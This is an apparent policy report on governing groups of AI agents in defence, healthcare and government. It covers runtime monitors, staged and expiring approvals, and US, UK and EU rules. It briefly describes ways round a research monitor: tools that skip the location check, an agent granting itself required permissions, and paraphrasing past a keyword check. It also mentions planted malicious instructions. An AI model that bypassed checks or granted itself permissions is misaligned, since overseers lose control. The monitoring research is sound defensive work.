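A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protection, so flying it under the medical marking is a misuse of the emblem. A filter that checked only step 4 would find nothing wrong. The monitor refuses step 4 because it combines information about where things are, what happened earlier and what the text means. It first tries each action on a copy of the simulated situation, and allows the real action only if the result would break no rule. When it refuses an action, it reports the rule and the evidence.

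Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor on nine prohibited sequences of actions and nine lawful ones. The monitor let seven prohibited sequences through when it used only one kind of information, and three when it used the best combination of two kinds. When it used all three kinds at its stricter setting, it stopped all nine prohibited sequences and refused none of the lawful ones. A filter that judged each action separately let six prohibited sequences through and refused three lawful ones.

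The researchers calculate that, with only nine cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 30 per cent. They therefore generated 400 varied scenarios for each of two military tasks. The monitor again made no mistakes, which lowered their upper estimate of the rate of missed violations to 1.8 per cent.

In another experiment, a simple planning program that did not know the rules had to deliver a casualty's record in 400 simulated missions. Without the monitor, the program broke a rule in 77 per cent of missions. With the monitor it broke none, but it delivered the record in 85 per cent of missions instead of 100 per cent, because in the rest it could not reach any permitted destination. In a small test with a language model, the monitor refused more requests in ordinary missions than in those where someone had planted a malicious instruction, so the agent often had to replan work that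 would not have broken any rule.

Kekatos and colleagues found two ways to get round their own monitor, even though the rules were correct. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without going through the location check, and the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. The researchers fixed both problems, and now accept permissions only from someone other than the agent. A tool that an organisation adds after approval could open a similar gap, so it needs its own test even if no rule has changed.

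All of this took place in simulation, and the researchers wrote the prohibited sequences themselves. Their text check only looks for certain keywords, so an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing. The results support runtime verification for kinds of violation that people have already identified and written rules for.

### Monitoring and approvals that expire

Some evidence can be gathered only while a system is in use. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and running it on a sample of the live cases handled by the version in use. If the two versions' answers differ by more than repeated runs normally do, accumulated memory may have changed the version in use. The frozen copy also helps detect slow decline, which a monitor can miss if its baseline for normal behaviour keeps being updated.

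A person has to trace the cause of a difference, because not every difference is a fault. A planning system, for example, may have changed its priorities in response to new intelligence. If the cause is a false memory, the correction must reach every summary and subagent that used it, which Richard and colleagues report is often difficult in current designs.

Staged fielding means widening a system's use step by step, using the evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. This may suit agents better than a single approval. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past experiments because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe in advance. One solution they raise is to treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice, building up evidence of its fitness over time. Another is to approve each plan instead of the agent.

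An expiring approval ends on a set date or after a set event unless someone renews it. The hospital could approve the warfarin system for six months and suspend it if the supplier changes the model, anyone adds a tool, or a monthly check of 100 notes finds too many omissions.

It is hard to decide how many omissions should lead to suspension. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a sample of 100 will contain two or more omissions about a quarter of the time, so a limit of two would often suspend an acceptable system. A limit of five would almost never do that, but if the rate rose to 3 per cent, any one monthly check would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching the limit. Larger samples help but require more checking. Richard and colleagues regard such thresholds as a main unsolved problem.

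The assurance case also needs to be updated as the system changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and recommends tracking the events that invalidate a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking claims to live measurements. For the hospital, the claim about omissions would then lapse when the monthly checks no longer supported it, even if nobody had reported harm.

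### Medicine, armed forces and policy advice

Medicine has long approved new drugs in stages, normally with small safety trials followed by larger trials of their effects, and monitoring continues after approval. A diagnostic system could follow a similar path. It would be tested first on old records, then on live cases with its output hidden from clinicians, then in supervised use in one department, and finally in a randomised trial that measured what happened to patients. In their published studies, MIRA and Microsoft's diagnostic panel have reached only the first stage.

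The US Food and Drug Administration can also approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This approach could work for a planned change of model or a new tool. It is less suited to changes in an agent's memory, because nobody can list in advance what the agent will store.

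Armed forces also test in stages, from components to complete systems, and an authority outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field a system. But Richard and colleagues found that retesting follows declared software releases, so it can miss changes that occur between them.

Commanders also have fewer outcomes to learn from. A hospital can follow thousands of similar patients, but an army can't randomise its battles, and its enemy adapts. The nearest substitute is an exercise, where an army could copy medicine's hidden-output stage by running the agents alongside a planning staff and then comparing the two sets of plans.

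A ministry could first test the agents on questions it has already settled, where it knows which evidence mattered. The agents and human analysts could then each prepare a briefing on a live question, and a reviewer could compare the two without knowing which was which. A minister would see the agents' work only after that. Officials could also record the agents' predictions before a policy takes effect and score them later, though a single policy, such as a driving charge, gives only one result.

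Planned-change rules would also be useful here. If officials use a general commercial assistant, its supplier might replace the model between two drafts of the same briefing. The ministry could require a fixed model version in its contract or rerun a set of old questions after each update. It could also approve the agents for one job, such as sorting responses to a single consultation, and end the approval when that job is done.

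### Is this too slow?

AI models change so quickly that a two-year trial may test a system that nobody uses any more. Topol expects this problem with the randomised trial he proposes. Delaying a new version can also do harm, if it would have caught a heart attack that the old one missed.

Much of the testing is fairly quick, though. If each of the 300 runs takes ten minutes, ten copies of the system can finish them in five hours. At five minutes a note, each pharmacist needs 25 hours to check them all. The hospital has to define an omission and choose most of the cases only once, because it can reuse them to test the next version. It should replace some cases each time so that developers don't tune the system to the test.

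Rules outside the model can also remain in place when the model changes. Kekatos and colleagues give this as one reason for runtime verification, since armed forces buy models that suppliers update on their own schedule. Adapting the monitor from medical flights to supply convoys took about forty lines of new material. However, the researchers had designed the two sets of scenarios to match, so a less similar task would probably take more work.

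Finding out whether a system improves outcomes for patients or missions still takes time. A trial could test a hospital's whole way of using the system, including updates that pass the hospital's checks, instead of one fixed version. The results would then still be relevant when the trial ended, although it would be harder to tell which version was responsible for any improvement.

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every new version. When the need is urgent, it can approve a narrower task for a shorter time. In a war, a planning system might handle fuel deliveries for 60 days while tests of its strike planning continue. Officials may keep renewing a temporary approval out of habit, so each renewal should require new test results.

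## What laws and official policies require

Few laws or official policies mention groups of AI agents, and none of the main ones requires every safeguard described so far. An organisation's duties depend mostly on what its system is for. A hospital's diagnostic agents may count as a medical device, which brings many legal duties. The strictest rules cover weapons and decisions about individual people, so they often don't apply to agents that recommend targets or draft policy options.

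### American defence policy

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Unless an exception applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding.

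These reviews don't normally cover a planning system that only recommends targets, because it is not a weapon. The directive mentions software that points out or ranks possible targets, but only as a function of a weapon whose operator chooses the target. In the island garrison example, the directive would cover the missile but probably not the agents that proposed firing it.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends partly on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If an army connected planning agents to such a weapon, it could remove the human step by changing a procedure, without new software.

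In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive.

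Joint targeting doctrine is closer to advisory work, because it sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future. A human currently initiates each action, but the chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

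The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but contains none. The chapter is about the future and doesn't authorise anyone to field such a system now, but it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders can't easily check the wording, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

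The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 covers agents, mostly to speed up their adoption. The War Department lists battle management agents among the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The strategy also aims to give the department the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a board that can waive many requirements not set by statute. Thirty days is long enough for several hundred automated test runs, but probably not for a large exercise with a planning staff.

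Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon rule has required software teams to treat AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes that affect safety or security, and the team must record which models and versions it used. The review requirement is therefore clearer for an agent that writes safety-critical code for a planning system than for an agent that writes the plan.

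### The audit of Pentagon oversight

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how far the Pentagon follows its own AI policy. The policy consists of ethical principles and six tenets for "Responsible AI", including testing and continuous monitoring. Unlike the weapons directive, the tenets apply to all kinds of AI, but they come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, stressed in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo is "not a department instruction".

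GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, surveyed officials about ten AI projects, which included agentic AI and automatic target recognition. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. A lack of continuous monitoring is a serious gap for agents whose memory grows in use.

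Oversight at headquarters was also limited. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April 2026.

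GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed to both, ExecutiveGov reported in *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

The ten projects GAO examined can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378 that the department had reported, and some of the ten were at an early stage. GAO also checked whether teams followed the policy, which doesn't show whether their systems were safe.

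Another GAO review, described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, found that programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes fall outside the formal mandate of its independent test office. By May 2026 the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how its reorganisation had affected testing.

### Britain, the law of armed conflict and the UN

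British policy has a wider scope than the American weapons directive. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 covers AI throughout defence, including decision support, and its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. Neither phrase specifies how long a planning staff's review should take or what the reviewer must be able to see.

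The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a discussion of AI agents. Participants observed that adding agents to a system adds points where it can fail. They also asked what training would enable people to disagree with an agent, and thought that existing benchmarks did not yet test people and machines working together. These points were raised in discussion and are not binding.

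The law of armed conflict applies to the use of advisory agents more reliably than any of these policies, because it places duties on people whatever tools they use. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. In the garrison example, if a drone could inspect the warehouse that the old database entry lists as disused, sending it would probably be feasible, and the duty to check remains even if the agents present the entry as reliable.

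The protocol also requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether decision support software counts as a means or method. A state that decides it does not count could review a missile without reviewing the AI agents that advise on its use.

Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced draft text but no treaty. In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but the group works by consensus, so a few states can delay progress. The draft covers systems that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention. Such a treaty would not cover most advisory agents, unless states agreed that approving every recommendation does not count as human intervention.

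### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its Claude models were deployed on classified networks. The Pentagon later wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon objected partly on grounds of authority. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The Pentagon also objected that a model that refuses a task during an operation could make the operation fail.

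When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

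On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority based its decision on how Anthropic enforced its terms. The company had trained restrictions into Claude that had already stopped the model from doing some tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority therefore thought it reasonable to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

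After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider ban remained blocked. Anthropic said in September that it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

The two exceptions would have done little to govern advisory agents in any case, because neither mentions target recommendations. US forces used Claude in operations against Iran while Anthropic still insisted on its limits. A buyer can also switch suppliers. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reported that the Pentagon had pointed to its partnerships with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX.

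The majority has a point about predictability, because a commander needs to know beforehand what a system will refuse to do. But that seems to support limits that both sides can inspect and test more than it supports having no limits. Fixed rules outside the model would suit this purpose better than restrictions inside it.

### When medical advice counts as a device

American law turns on whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

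1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The warfarin system could qualify if its note cites the entry in the patient's record and the evidence for the drug interaction. A diagnosis that an orchestrator merges from several panels is harder to fit under the fourth condition, because its basis may be spread across dozens of messages. The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, on the grounds that the doctor has no time to review anything. If the hospital added a subagent that reads scans, that function would be a device even if the other agents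 stayed the same.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. It previously expected such software to offer a list of options.

The exemption relies heavily on the doctor's review. An exempt system needs no FDA authorisation, and its maker does not have to report injuries as a device manufacturer would. The trials of automation bias suggest that doctors' ability to review recommendations is weak protection if nobody measures whether they actually review them.

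In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision-support software as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data. There is no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. However, many such products currently fall into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

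EU law is the strictest of the three as written. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device, so the warfarin system would count as one. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into at least the second of the four risk classes, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. A hospital that builds a system for its own use can avoid that assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

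Medical devices that need an independent assessment also count as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for medical software, including an exemption for devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements.

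### Governments that use AI

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of human oversight in any of the three settings. A developer must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- interrupt it safely

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must log events automatically, and the organisation must normally keep the logs for at least six months. These rules cover most of what a reviewer needs, but the article sets no minimum review time or maximum workload, so well-trained reviewers with a stop button could still lack the time for a proper check.

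These duties apply only to uses that the act classes as high-risk. In government, the list includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and some uses in policing, migration and justice. For these uses, the same amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list does not include drafting options for a minister, sorting consultation responses or simulating voters. Article 14 would therefore not cover the agents that prepared the driving charge, although the charge affects far more people than one benefits decision. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

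European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A benefits office whose staff nearly always follow an agent's assessment might face the same argument. But the rule protects only individuals whose data the system processes, so it does not help a minister who receives an incomplete shortlist of options.

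US federal agencies must follow a memo on AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memo does not cover national security systems.

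The "principal basis" test could cover advice as well as automated action, so it suits agents better than a test based only on who signs the decision. Agents whose analysis largely determined a new safety standard would arguably meet it, though a tool that drafts a briefing rarely would.

Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, but compliance is uneven. GAO testified that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had not yet acted on a recommendation to update its inventory. GAO also reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons learned.

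The most specific official advice on groups of agents is not binding. Australia's government commissioned the 2026 study by Reid and colleagues, which identifies who can control each risk and which risks nobody can control. For organisations that share an environment, it suggests an agreement that could require each member to test its agents, share monitoring data and accept automatic cut-offs when the agents behave suspiciously. Singapore's IMDA framework is also voluntary. Binding rules generally treat a system as a single thing with an identifiable provider, which fits poorly when an orchestrator belongs to one organisation and its subagents to three others.

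### The three settings compared

| | Defence | Healthcare | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Required for weapons, with a general duty to verify targets | The US exemption depends on it; the EU will require design for oversight from August 2028 | Required for some decisions about individuals, rarely for policy advice |
| Testing | Reviews for autonomous weapons; mostly internal policy for advisory systems | Evidence before sale for regulated devices, often not for exempt software | Required for high-impact uses in US agencies, and for high-risk uses in the EU from December 2027 |
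| Record-keeping | Detailed for AI-written code, less clear for agents' advice | Technical files and injury reports for devices | Public inventories in the US; logs for high-risk uses in the EU from December 2027 |
| Outside scrutiny | Auditors and legislators, limited by secrecy | Regulators, and independent assessors for many devices in the EU | Auditors, courts, parliaments and the press |

Healthcare has the strongest checks before use, but only if the software counts as a medical device. Defence has the weakest outside scrutiny, and its errors can be the hardest to undo. Government is open to more critics than healthcare or defence, but they usually see the finished policy and not the agents' work. None of the main rules in these three fields requires an organisation to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch.

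### Binding rules or speed

Supporters of binding rules can point to the GAO audit, which found uneven compliance with a non-binding policy. They can also cite a technical argument from *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why they fired. Newer systems that use trained models may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data, and the group worries about plans to use such models far beyond air defence. The argument concerns autonomous weapons, but a planning agent in an unfamiliar war has the same weakness.

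Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has warned that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill. The bill would make human judgement a legal requirement and require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons and details of its safety testing. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve.

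The opposing argument is that delay also does harm. The Acceleration Strategy says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. An army that takes a year to approve a missile-defence aid may face an enemy that approved one in a month. In medicine, a small company may be unable to afford an approval that a large one can. Rules can also be written before anyone knows how to meet them. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

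Fewer rules would help if paperwork is slowing adoption, but if commanders and doctors hesitate because they don't trust the systems, good testing could speed it up. The Pentagon gives this second argument as the reason for its Responsible AI policy. GAO repeats the claim, but its audit did not measure whether projects that followed the policy's tenets reached users sooner.

Some rules also cost much more to follow than others. Requiring a planning system to record its sources and model version, or requiring serious incidents to be reported afterwards, takes almost no staff time during an operation. Requiring enough reviewers to check every recommendation properly costs far more. The recording and reporting rules are much easier to justify now, because they would still make sense after the next change of model and would produce the evidence needed to decide whether the extra reviewers are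 worth paying for.
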